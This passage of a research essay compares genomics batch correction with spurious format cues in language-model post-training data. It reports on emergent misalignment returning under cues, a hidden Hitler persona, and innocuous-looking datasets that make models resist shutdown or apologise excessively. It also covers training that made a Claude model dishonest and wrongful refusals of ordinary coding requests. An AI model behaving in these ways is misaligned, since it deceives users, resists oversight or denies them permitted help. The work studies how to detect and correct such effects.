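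Other studies found narrower benefits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic and format labels did not. The improvement also appeared only with longer prompts. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that full addresses helped more than site names alone, whereas Gao and colleagues found almost no difference.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, explain why prompt length matters. They generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training sentences had tags revealing some or all of the choices. The table shows how often the trained models completed untagged sentences grammatically.

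| Choices revealed by tags in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed tags didn't learn to recognise the grammar from a few tokens, because the tags often already identified it. Many prompts to a chat model are short, so detailed chunk tags could cause a similar problem in post-training.

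Higuchi and colleagues also show that tagging differs from backdoor adjustment when the tag is missing. The model then still weights each source by how likely the prompt is to have come from it, just like a model trained without labels. Leaving out the tag therefore doesn't average out the chunk, because the model infers it from the format.

A developer could get the adjusted average by keeping the tags when the model is used. For each request, a program would draw one chunk tag at random, using the content-based weights described earlier, and the model would write the whole response under that tag. Over many requests, the responses would follow the adjusted distribution. This is only a proposal, and users might not like answers that change style at random.

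What the model learned about each source also remains after training without tags. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the finished model was several times less likely to produce toxic output when Wikipedia's address was put before the text. On a common-sense test, it scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

### Inoculation prompting

When training examples contain an unwanted behaviour, inoculation prompting adds an instruction to produce that behaviour. Suppose a dataset teaches a model to answer in French, but all its answers are in capital letters. The developer adds "Write in capitals" to every prompt during training and leaves it out afterwards. Ideally, the model then answers in French without the capitals.

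Two groups published the technique in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. One paper suggests that the technique works by reducing the pressure on the model to change. The other gives a simple mathematical account, in which training moves a trait towards a level *T*\* that depends on the training data but not on the instruction. If *T*\* is 0.9 and the model normally shows the trait at 0.2, training has to raise it by 0.7. If the instruction alone raises the trait to 0.85, training has to raise it by only another 0.05.

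In the regression, the instruction is *b*, and leaving it out sets *b* to 0. But if every training example has the instruction, *b* is 1 in every row, and a regression can't separate *γ* from the baseline *μ*. A language model can separate them only because it has already learned what the instruction means. This fits the first paper's finding that instructions worked only when their meaning matched the trait.

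A developer could try this on NuminaMath by adding "Use SymPy" to the prompts whose responses use it. The instruction would then predict the code better than LaTeX does. The other maths chunks would provide examples without the instruction, so *b* would vary, as a covariate should.

The technique has known side effects. Inoculating a model against Spanish also changed how much it wrote in capitals, and the researchers couldn't explain why. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists further drawbacks, including that the technique works only on behaviours the model can already produce on request.

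Their alternative is closer to a batch coefficient. They first train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on examples of only the unwanted behaviour. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the mixed data with the first attached. Finally, they discard the first adapter, much as an analyst drops *γb*. In nine experiments, this method and its variants gave the best average trade-offs between keeping wanted behaviour and suppressing unwanted behaviour, but the margins of error were too wide to say how much better they were. The basic version suppressed the unwanted behaviour strongly but lost more of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did.

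### Behaviour that returns with a cue

The main evidence against relying on these methods comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

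The researchers tested three remedies: mixing in benign data, training on benign data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. With each remedy, models showed little or no misalignment on standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then asked the same questions with cues from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

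| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The mixed data effectively consisted of two chunks, insecure answers to coding requests and benign answers to ordinary chat, so format predicted the kind of answer. Adding more benign chat would make the insecure answers rarer but leave that correlation intact.

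A topic can also be a cue. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Later benign training worked much better than mixing. The remaining 0.41% is about ten times the rate without the cue, but only about one answer in 250.

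The results for inoculation prompting were less predictable. One dataset trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever the user asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts with that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction.

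Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%, compared with the original 31%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of responses, even though it means the opposite of that instruction. With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

Conditioning can therefore make a behaviour depend on a cue without removing the behaviour. In a regression, the batch effect has its own coefficient, and setting *b* to 0 removes it completely. A language model, however, can learn to produce a behaviour in response to any prompt feature that accompanied it in training. Leaving out the instruction removes one of those features, but a user may include another by accident.

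Some changes to training reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. The first change didn't help every model, and neither eliminated the problem.

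In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add the rows with *b* = 0 that ordinary inoculation lacks. They take a small set of examples without the unwanted behaviour, 5% of the data in their main tests, and pair them with varied ordinary prompts. They repeat these examples to fill 25% of training and add the inoculation instruction to everything else. In all six experiments, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less.

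Giving an ordinary prompt to an example that contained the unwanted behaviour made the behaviour much more likely to reappear, whereas inoculating a clean example did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore inoculate it.

Dubiński and colleagues still consider the three remedies potentially useful. The remedies often eliminate misaligned answers to ordinary prompts and make them less common when a cue is present, but the researchers worry that a developer will take the absence of misaligned answers to standard questions as proof that the behaviour is gone. Their experiments were small and artificial and didn't include reinforcement learning, where Anthropic researchers had reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

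## Where the comparison with genomics fails

When a laboratory's readings shift because it opened a new reagent lot, the shift contains no biology and nobody wants to keep it. But a developer builds a chunk to change how a model behaves, so a method that removed every difference between chunks would also remove what the model was supposed to learn. Two other problems are that nobody can subtract a chunk effect from text and that chunk and content often coincide completely.

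### Format that belongs to the lesson

A prompt's format should sometimes affect the response. For example, a user who sends data in JSON probably wants JSON back.

Language is a harder case. A model should answer a Malay question in Malay, but Tülu 3 also answers it more briefly. When Murray and colleagues asked how many planets the solar system has, the model gave the number and named all eight in English, but gave only the number in Malay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model's answers to contested political questions can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request.

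The same format feature can therefore have a wanted and an unwanted effect on one response. A developer would have to decide what each feature may change:

| Format feature | May change | Should not change |
|---|---|---|
| JSON in the prompt | The layout of the answer | The facts in it |
| Malay | The language of the answer | How complete it is |
| LaTeX | How the answer typesets formulas | Whether it uses SymPy |
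| Formal vocabulary | The tone | Whether it contains code |
| A short question about an invention | The length | Whether it accepts a true claim |

Genomics researchers can usually start by presuming that a difference between batches is an artefact if nothing known about the samples explains it. Developers can't presume this about chunks, because they wanted the chunks to differ. Genomics researchers do still have to judge whether some differences are real. One hospital may have sicker patients as well as a different scanner, and surrogate variable analysis removed real sex differences from the stem-cell data until the researchers declared sex as a signal.

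This is most damaging to methods that remove everything associated with the chunk label, such as centring, ComBat, Harmony and LEACE. Surrogate variable analysis is also affected, because the developer would have to specify every wanted effect of format in advance. Comparing pooled and within-chunk associations is less affected because it only produces a list for someone to judge.

### Boundaries that the examples leave open

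In most research on shortcuts, the right answer is clear. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach, everyone agrees that it is wrong. The right answer is less clear in post-training because the data seldom shows where a behaviour should stop.

The boundary matters because many behaviours exclude each other. For example, a model can't refuse a request and also carry it out. Murray and colleagues suggest this may be why SURF found so many wrongful refusals and rebuttals, which conflict directly with helpfulness and instruction-following.

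Some of the errors would be errors wherever the boundary was reasonably drawn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary PHP function for buying vouchers and warned that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. When a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying, the model called this an amusing riddle and answered that the son was a donkey.

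The missing boundary also changes what complete confounding means. Researchers can't tell from a completely confounded study whether a gene is more active in tumours. Similarly, no analysis in the earlier example could separate the effect of danger on refusals from the effect of the template. But the developer doesn't have to estimate the right response to a harmless request in the template, because they already know they want a helpful answer and can write one.

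Some boundaries are harder to draw. Two sensible developers might disagree about how much detail to give on a dangerous chemical, and no statistical method can settle the disagreement.

### Rules that depend on combinations

Most genomics corrections assume that a batch shifts each gene's readings and perhaps stretches them. An analyst who suspects something more complicated can add an interaction term to the equation from the beginning:

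*y* = *μ* + *βg* + *γb* + *δgb* + *ε*

Here *δ* is the additional effect when *g* and *b* are both 1. This works well when only a few combinations matter. A table with 2,000 format features has 1,999,000 possible pairs and about 1.3 billion possible triples, and the developer would have to test them separately for each behaviour.

Language models learn rules that depend on combinations. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to confirm correct sums of two small numbers. It said most of them were wrong, with exceptions when the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. Adding a separate effect for each number can't describe that pattern.

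The experiments with insecure code are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the data. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers when they combined ordinary questions with a coding format, although insecure code and ordinary chat were separate in the training data. A correction based on the mixture would have had few or no examples of that combination.

The effect also wasn't proportional to the amount of insecure code. When insecure code rose from 20% to 90% of the data, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose only from 22.3% to 25.0% for GPT-4o, and from 31.2% to 43.3% for GPT-4.1. On one question, which offered the model a wish, adding more insecure code made misaligned answers less common over part of the range. This drop is unlikely to be chance, because the researchers trained six models at each of three key shares, and the margins of error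 at the highest and lowest points didn't overlap.

Murray and colleagues also interpret the drop in false denials after they removed the rest of CoCoNot as evidence of an interaction between datasets. This evidence is weaker, because the same drop would occur if each set of examples simply added to the tendency to rebut.

Some evidence also suggests that simple additive models are often good enough. When Ai2 fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 without its three safety chunks, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while every other benchmark score changed by less than two points. Newer models may also have fewer of these rules. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 behaves more consistently than less capable Claude models when the same situation is worded in different ways. But benchmark averages and broad audits could both miss a narrow trigger.

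ComBat and RUV work poorly when a chunk's effect depends on the content, because they assume the unwanted factor adds to the signal. The connected designs described earlier are also weaker in this case, since they assume that the effects of chunk and content add up. Harmony is less affected because it estimates a separate correction for each cluster, but the developer still needs clusters that match the combinations that matter.

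### Small chunks with large effects

A small batch has little effect on an ordinary average. If 220 of 939,344 samples have readings 10 units too high, the average rises by about 0.002 units.

In Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture, 220 prompts, or 0.02% of the total, were apparently enough to make the model sometimes credit other companies' models to Ai2. Ai2 wrote only 24 different prompts of this kind and repeated them to reach roughly that number. A lack of information about Claude is unlikely to explain the errors about it, because Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023 and the underlying Llama model's training data runs to December 2023.

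The number of other questions about who made a language model is probably a better comparison for the 220 prompts than the size of the whole mixture. Before training, Ai2 filtered out responses in existing datasets that contained information about models or their developers. The 220 prompts may therefore have been almost the only questions of this kind left, and the answer to all of them was Ai2. The filter probably also removed examples that would have taught Tülu 3 when Ai2 is not the right answer.

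This fits the earlier account of why format predicts the response. To lower its training loss, a model needs the right probabilities for each kind of prompt, so a chunk that supplies nearly all the examples of one kind can determine how the model responds to that kind. By contrast, the far more common phrase "I hope it is correct" appears mainly in answers to multi-part maths problems.

The evidence is incomplete because Murray and colleagues used TURF to link the fault to the 220 prompts but did not report retraining the model without them. They also give examples of the false claims but do not report how often the model makes them.

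A rare cell type can vanish in a tissue-wide average, so genomics researchers usually analyse each type separately. The same approach would help here, because measures that cover the whole data mixture are too coarse to detect so few prompts. A comparison restricted to questions about AI companies would find them immediately, but only if somebody thought to group those questions together.

If a model can learn the wrong boundary from 220 examples, training it on a few hundred questions about who made Claude, Gemini or Llama might correct that boundary.

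### Prompts that nobody has written yet

A geneticist comparing tumours with healthy tissue wants to estimate *β*, a difference that already exists, whereas a developer wants a model to respond well to prompts that users haven't sent yet. Of two faults, the one that is worse for the geneticist can therefore be the less serious one for the developer.

For a developer, the number of failures that a spurious trigger causes is roughly

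failures = user prompts × share with the format × rise in failure rate

Suppose a question template appears in 1 of every 100,000 user prompts and raises the rate of wrongful refusals by 60 percentage points. In a million prompts, it causes about 6 extra refusals. If bulleted lists appear in 10% of prompts and raise the rate by 2 points, they cause about 2,000. Ranking the two by effect size would put the template first.

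A developer can't tell from the training mixture how often users write in each format. Past conversations provide an estimate, but people change how they write prompts as they find new uses for a model. The formula also gives every failure the same weight, although one wrongful refusal in an emergency may matter more than a hundred unneeded code samples.

The goal also affects how serious a false alarm is. A geneticist who reports a difference that doesn't exist has published an error, whereas a developer who adds 50 counterexamples for a harmless correlation has only wasted an afternoon. Deleting a chunk by mistake is much worse, so the developer should have stronger evidence before doing that.

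Some genomics methods do share the developer's goal. Frozen surrogate variable analysis, for example, prepares a classifier for future patients. These methods are probably the better ones to borrow. Backdoor adjustment belongs with them, since researchers judge it by how well it predicts when the link between source and label changes. Methods whose main strength is an accurate p-value for existing data are less useful, although they can still help a developer decide which correlations to investigate.

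### Side effects that the examples don't show

All the detection methods so far search the data for a format feature, a pair of correlated features or a group of similar responses. But some training data changes a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would connect with the change.

Ye and colleagues looked for such datasets on purpose. A dataset had to raise the rate of a chosen behaviour, read like ordinary post-training data and have an effect that readers wouldn't expect. One of their search methods works like selective breeding:

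1. A language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, and another turns each description into a dataset.
2. The researchers fine-tune a small Qwen model on each dataset and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
3. Each description gets a fitness score of *b*^0.8 × *E*^0.2, where *b* is high if the data seems natural and its effect is hard to guess, and *E* is how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour.
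4. The best descriptions survive, and a language model makes small edits to produce the next generation.

Doubling *b* raises the fitness by 74%, while doubling *E* raises it by only 15%, so the search favours innocent-looking data over strong effects. This may be one reason the effects are often modest.

Another method starts by instructing a teacher model to have the unwanted trait. The teacher answers ordinary prompts, and a filter and a language-model judge discard every answer that hints at the trait. A second model trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the trait.

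The four search methods together produced 9,119 candidates, and a stronger judge confirmed the effect in 6,575 of them. One dataset contained everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, and a judge rated it as natural as real Tülu 3 data, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. For 20% of the collection, all three language models serving as auditors picked the wrong behaviour from a list of eight.

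Machine-learning researchers also found the task hard. The 21 whose predictions counted saw ten examples from each dataset, could open the rest, and typically spent 2.6 minutes on the task.

| | Named any behaviour the data causes | Named the behaviour the search was aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first column needs care because most of the datasets cause several behaviours. About 67% of the datasets in the study made models resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers scored. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second column is a better measure of skill, and the model is still well ahead on it. A developer who had to think of possible side effects without a list of eight would find the task harder.

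The business-skills training of Claude Opus 4.7 is a real case. Ye and colleagues call the material a dataset, but Anthropic's account refers to "training" and "training environments", so it may have consisted of reinforcement learning tasks. The training also covered resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that it "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", but doesn't explain how. A model rewarded for good deals may learn to mislead suppliers to get them. If that happened here, the dishonesty came from what the training rewarded, and correcting for format would not have prevented it.

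Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, the new model avoided the earlier misconduct but made less money because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Removing the whole source of the fault also removed a wanted skill, which is a familiar kind of over-correction. Anthropic says it is working on training that teaches business skills without the dishonesty.

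Opus 4.8 is somewhat worse than its predecessor at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an AI agent. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that this is another effect of the loss of practice against adversarial agents. That is plausible, but successive models differ in many ways, and Anthropic doesn't make the connection.

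Hidden side effects are hard to find with any method that starts from the examples. A table of format features has no column for them, and an autoencoder search finds no unusual pair. TURF looks for training responses that resemble the failure, and there may be none. The most direct way to find such an effect is to train a model on the data and test it.

### What developers can do that biologists can't

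Developers can rewrite any prompt or response, create missing combinations of format and content, and train a new model on the result. Biologists can't turn a tumour into healthy tissue to supply a missing combination of tissue type and batch, and they can remeasure a sample only if some of it is left. Retraining is the most valuable of the developers' options because it lets them measure a chunk's effect on a model instead of inferring it from correlations.

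Retraining a model without a given chunk can also take a manageable amount of compute. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 32 GPUs six hours, or 192 GPU-hours. Leaving out each of its 19 chunks in turn would take about 3,650 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 3,200 that Ai2 used to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version once. Leaving out every pair of chunks to look for interactions would take 171 runs and about 33,000 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the later stages of training. Detecting small effects would also require repeated runs, since changing only the random seed moved the 70-billion-parameter model's average score between 70.0 and 72.6.

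Using smaller models can further reduce the compute needed for the search. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each of their 6,575 datasets. In 72% of cases, the effect first found in the smallest Qwen model appeared in all five, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. A developer could therefore train a small model on each new chunk as an early warning.

The warning would be least reliable for datasets that auditors misjudge, which is where it is most needed. Only 53% of the datasets that all three auditors had misjudged affected all five models. Some side effects also disappeared when the researchers retrained the same model on the same data.

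Retraining also reveals only the behaviours that someone measures. A developer who had tested a model on Opus 4.7's business training and measured only its profits would probably have seen an improvement.

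## What has been validated, and what a proper test would look like

A batch correction can make batches overlap on a plot by removing the biology along with the batch effect. Genomics researchers therefore test corrections on data where they know what the result should be. In the Quartet comparison, for example, samples from the same person should group together after correction. They also correct data that has no batch effect, to see whether the method changes it, and check whether well-established biological patterns survive.

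### Data with nothing to correct

Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, tested eight common methods on batches that didn't exist. They took public data on cells from human blood and gut and from mouse brain and heart, then randomly labelled half the cells in each dataset as batch A and half as batch B. Random halves differ only by chance, so a good method should change almost nothing. They repeated the split 25 times. (The simulated genes on which Nygaard and colleagues tested ComBat were null data of a similar kind.)

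| Method | Effect on data that needed no correction |
|---|---|
| Harmony | Smallest changes overall |
| ComBat | Small changes to clusters, but many false gene differences in some analyses |
| Seurat | Moderate changes to clusters and many false gene differences |
| ComBat-seq, BBKNN | New clusters, some made up mostly of one fake batch |
| MNN | New clusters, different neighbours for most cells and many false gene differences |
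| SCVI, LIGER | Largest changes to clusters, and different neighbours for most cells |

Antonsson and Melsted measured agreement between the original and corrected clusters with an index that is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance agreement. On one set of blood cells, ComBat scored 0.93, Harmony 0.92 and Seurat 0.82, and the other methods scored considerably lower. For comparison, they also discarded half of the sequencing data from one batch. Only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed the clusters less than discarding the data did.

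Correction sometimes greatly increased the number of genes found to differ. Out of 2,000 genes, 179 differed between two types of immune cell in the original data, but more than 800 did after correction with MNN or Seurat. In the gut cells, the count rose from around 200 to around 1,900 when the researchers corrected the data with ComBat, MNN or Seurat and then included batch in the regression.

Harmony is the only method that Antonsson and Melsted recommend. It had an advantage in the gene comparisons because it doesn't change the gene readings. But it was also the only method designed to correct less where the batches already mix well, and it did worse when the researchers tried to turn this feature off. They advise clustering the corrected data, then comparing genes in the uncorrected data with batch as a covariate.

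A method that did nothing would get a perfect score on this null test, so researchers also need a test with a real batch effect. For example, ComBat did well on most of the null tests, but earlier studies found that newer methods remove real batch effects better.

A developer could run the null test on a post-training mixture without training a model. If they split NuminaMath's roughly 64,000 prompts at random into two fake chunks, the reweighting formula should give every prompt a weight close to 1. The typical error for prompts with LaTeX would be less than 1%, but it would rise to about 10% in a group of 250 prompts with the same share of LaTeX. The developer should therefore pull the weights of small groups towards 1, much as ComBat pulls estimates for small batches towards typical values.

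### Signal that should survive

Somekh, Shen-Orr and Kohane (2019), in *Batch correction evaluation framework using a-priori gene-gene associations*, tested for over-correction with pairs of genes. For fat tissue, they used 1,796 pairs that thousands of earlier experiments had linked and 1,179 pairs with little evidence of a link. After a good correction, the two genes in each linked pair should still be correlated, while those in the other pairs should not be.

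Somekh and colleagues compared five corrections on six tissues from deceased donors. ComBat and regression on known factors, such as the time between death and sampling, did best. Methods that estimated hidden factors pushed the correlations between genes towards zero in both groups. For example, two genes involved in the body's response to insulin had a correlation of 0.53 after regression on known factors, but about 0 after they removed principal components. They didn't test surrogate variable analysis, which protects the signals the analyst declares.

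Over-correction can also erase rare groups. *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration* (Li, Lücken and colleagues, 2026) describes an atlas of the human lung that combined 14 datasets. The original studies had identified regulatory T cells and the cells that produce platelets, but after correction nobody could distinguish them from other cells. Correcting a post-training mixture could likewise erase a behaviour that only a few hundred prompts teach.

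A developer could run the same check on a mixture, using the earlier table of what each format feature may change and what it should not. A correction that weakened the wanted and unwanted links equally would be useless.

### When there are many sources of variation

Correction can do more harm than good when data comes from very many sources. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for experiment-specific variability in expression compendia can remove underlying signals*, studied compendia, or large collections of samples from separate experiments. They trained a neural network on 989 samples from a bacterium and used it to simulate 6,000 more. They split the simulated samples into anywhere from 1 to 6,000 groups, shifted each gene by a random amount in each group, and tried to remove the shifts by regression.

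With a few groups, the shifts hid the original pattern and the correction largely restored it. With thousands of groups, the uncorrected data resembled the original more closely than the corrected data did. Lee and colleagues got similar results with ComBat and with simulated human data.

This is partly because subtracting a group's average also removes any real signal in that average. If *n* samples fall at random into *P* groups, the correction removes about (*P* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the real variation. For 6,000 samples, that is 0.15% with 10 groups, 50% with 3,000 groups and all of it with 6,000. As the groups get smaller, the unwanted shifts also become less of a problem because they no longer move large blocks of samples together.

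Tülu 3 has 19 sources and 939,344 prompts, so the same formula gives about 0.002%. But the formula assumes that samples fall into groups at random, which isn't how developers assign prompts to chunks. Lee and colleagues also ran a simulation that is closer to a post-training mixture, in which each experiment was its own group. Correction then removed the real differences between experiments as well as the noise.

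A developer also cannot assume that the quirks of many small chunks will cancel out in a language model, since 220 prompts were apparently enough to make Tülu 3 give wrong answers about who made other models.

Lee and colleagues couldn't say how many sources are too many, because the answer depends on the size of the dataset and the strength of the signal. Their correction also matched the kind of noise they had added, so correction may work less well on real data. Most of the microbial compendia reviewed in *Using genome-wide expression compendia to study microorganisms* (Lee, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) had no batch correction.

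### The evidence for language models

The evidence gets weaker as the claims get closer to a working correction:

| Claim | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models respond to the wrong features of a prompt | Murray and colleagues: automated searches and format changes | Tests mostly used a single prompt and reply |
| Developers can trace these failures to training data | Murray and colleagues: TURF; Jiang and colleagues: autoencoder search | Both traced failures in the same mixture, Tülu 3 |
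| Changing the data changes the failure | Murray and colleagues: added and removed examples; Gui and Ji: rewrote them | No full reinforcement learning afterwards, or narrow tasks |
| Removing source information improves text embeddings | Fan and colleagues: clustering and search | The text that a model trains on stays the same |
| A genomics correction of the mixture improves a retrained model | None | No published study appears to have tried it |

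The first three rows show that the problem is real and that developers can treat it by changing the data, but they don't show that genomics methods would choose better changes than a developer who reads the examples and writes some new ones.

The nearest relative of the missing study estimates a hidden factor and then retrains the model, but it changes the training updates instead of the mixture. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, call their method GRASP. It has three steps:

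1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with an adapter.
2. For each weight matrix, find the single pattern that explains most of the change. Mathematically, this is *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are the leading singular vectors of the change.
3. Discard the adapter and train a new one. At each step, remove the part of the gradient *G* (the direction of the next update) that follows the pattern: *G*′ = *G* − ⟨*G*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ.

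The model keeps whatever it already knew about the factor, but training can't strengthen its reliance on it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that the leading pattern matches the spurious factor under three conditions. The factor has to push the weights in the same direction in every example, the wanted task has to spread over many directions, and the factor has to push harder than the task does. With plenty of data, the match is at least

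1 − 2*m*/(*a*√*r*)

where *a* is the average strength of the spurious push, *m* is the strength of the task's average push and *r* is the number of directions it covers. If the spurious push is five times as strong and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

They tested GRASP on three datasets. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GRASP.

| Training data | Unwanted effect | Task that the data teaches |
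|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers: 4.0% → 0% | Writes insecure code: 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers: 2.7% → 0.5% | Follows the style of the data: 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning answers on other topics: 47.3% → 39.7% | Quality of financial advice: 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

In the last result, GRASP only reduced the damage from fine-tuning on both measures. Before any fine-tuning, the model had scored 1.69 for financial advice and given right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time.

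Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also chose datasets that plausibly met their conditions, with one unwanted factor running through most or all of the data. A chunked mixture has many weaker quirks, each in a small part of the data. The leading pattern in a full post-training run might well be something developers want, such as answering questions instead of continuing the text. GRASP would then stop the model from learning it, so developers would have to inspect each pattern before blocking it.

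### Experiments with planted correlations

A developer who plants a correlation knows exactly what a correction should remove. Shuieh and colleagues built the closest existing test bed. They trained 162 models across three sizes of Llama, nine datasets, two levels of contamination and three training methods. The methods were supervised fine-tuning and two forms of preference training: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses responses individually labelled as good or bad.

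The table shows average accuracy across the three model sizes, first with the pattern in 10% of the training data and then with it in 90%.

| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a certain common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
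| The same: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| The same: correct answers come from the last 70% of the document | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| The same: the preferred response is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Following instructions: the constraints use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

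On the other two instruction-following datasets, most models scored near zero at both levels, so those results say little.

No training method was best in every case. Preference training did better on maths, and supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about documents. But it also had the largest drop, which came when the data taught models to give no answer.

The irrelevant words and dates, the patterns most like a format quirk, changed average accuracy by at most 2.4 points. The models may still have learned them, because adding a pointless date to a correct answer doesn't lower accuracy. A better measure would be how often a model adds one.

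The test bed would need other changes before it could test a correction. Its patterns are mostly in the responses, whereas a spurious trigger is in the prompt. It has no models trained without the pattern, and none trained on corrected data. It also has only one model for each of its 162 combinations, so small differences could be due to chance.

One of the two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* includes some of what a proper test needs. It trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4. It then tested the model on reviews with the opposite correlation, where relying on ambiance would lower accuracy, and trained a second model on data without the correlation for comparison. The best of six inoculation instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy. A test of genomics methods could use the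 same design.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed here. It would add a version of Tülu 3's false denials to that model's fine-tuning mixture, after removing the existing questions about false inventions.

The researchers would add 4,000 questions about who invented or discovered something, split evenly between a chunk where the responses reject a false premise and one where they accept a true premise. Some questions are laid out as memos, with a reference number, a subject line and a sign-off. The layout has several parts because surrogate variable analysis is designed to find features that vary together.

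The link between layout and content would have three strengths:

- **Zero:** half the questions in each chunk use the memo layout.
- **Partial:** 90% of the false questions and 10% of the true ones use it.
- **Complete:** all the false questions and none of the true ones use it.

A model can't know whether every claim is true, so with a partial or complete link, the layout would help it lower its training loss. The researchers would compare five ways of handling the mixture:

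| Method | What the researchers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Train on the mixture as it is | How strong the fault is |
| Random reweighting | Shuffle the chunk weights among the 4,000 questions | Whether uneven weights alone reduce the fault |
| Chunk reweighting | Weight the questions so that layout no longer predicts the chunk | Whether correction works when the developer knows the link |
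| Hidden-factor reweighting | Estimate a surrogate variable and weight the questions so that it no longer predicts rejection | Whether correction works when the developer doesn't know the link |
| Bridging examples | Have a language model rewrite 400 questions in the opposite layout | Whether new combinations reduce the fault |

With a partial link, the rare combinations get a weight of 5 and the common ones a weight of 0.56. This reduces the effective sample size from 4,000 to 1,440, so random reweighting is a necessary control. The people who estimate the hidden factor shouldn't know the layout or which mixtures contain a link.

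With a complete link, reweighting is impossible, and the software should report this instead of returning weights. Rewriting 200 questions from each chunk would give this mixture the same counts as the one with a partial link. If a model trained on the rewritten mixture did worse than the uncorrected model trained on the partial-link mixture, the likely cause would be the rewriting. For instance, the language model might have left its own quirks in the rewritten questions.

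The main measurement would use 1,000 new questions with true premises, each written both as a memo and in plain form. If a model denied the premise in 35% of the memos and 5% of the plain versions, the trigger's effect would be 30 percentage points. The researchers would also measure how often the model still rejects false premises, and run the standard maths, code and safety tests to check that it has kept its other skills.

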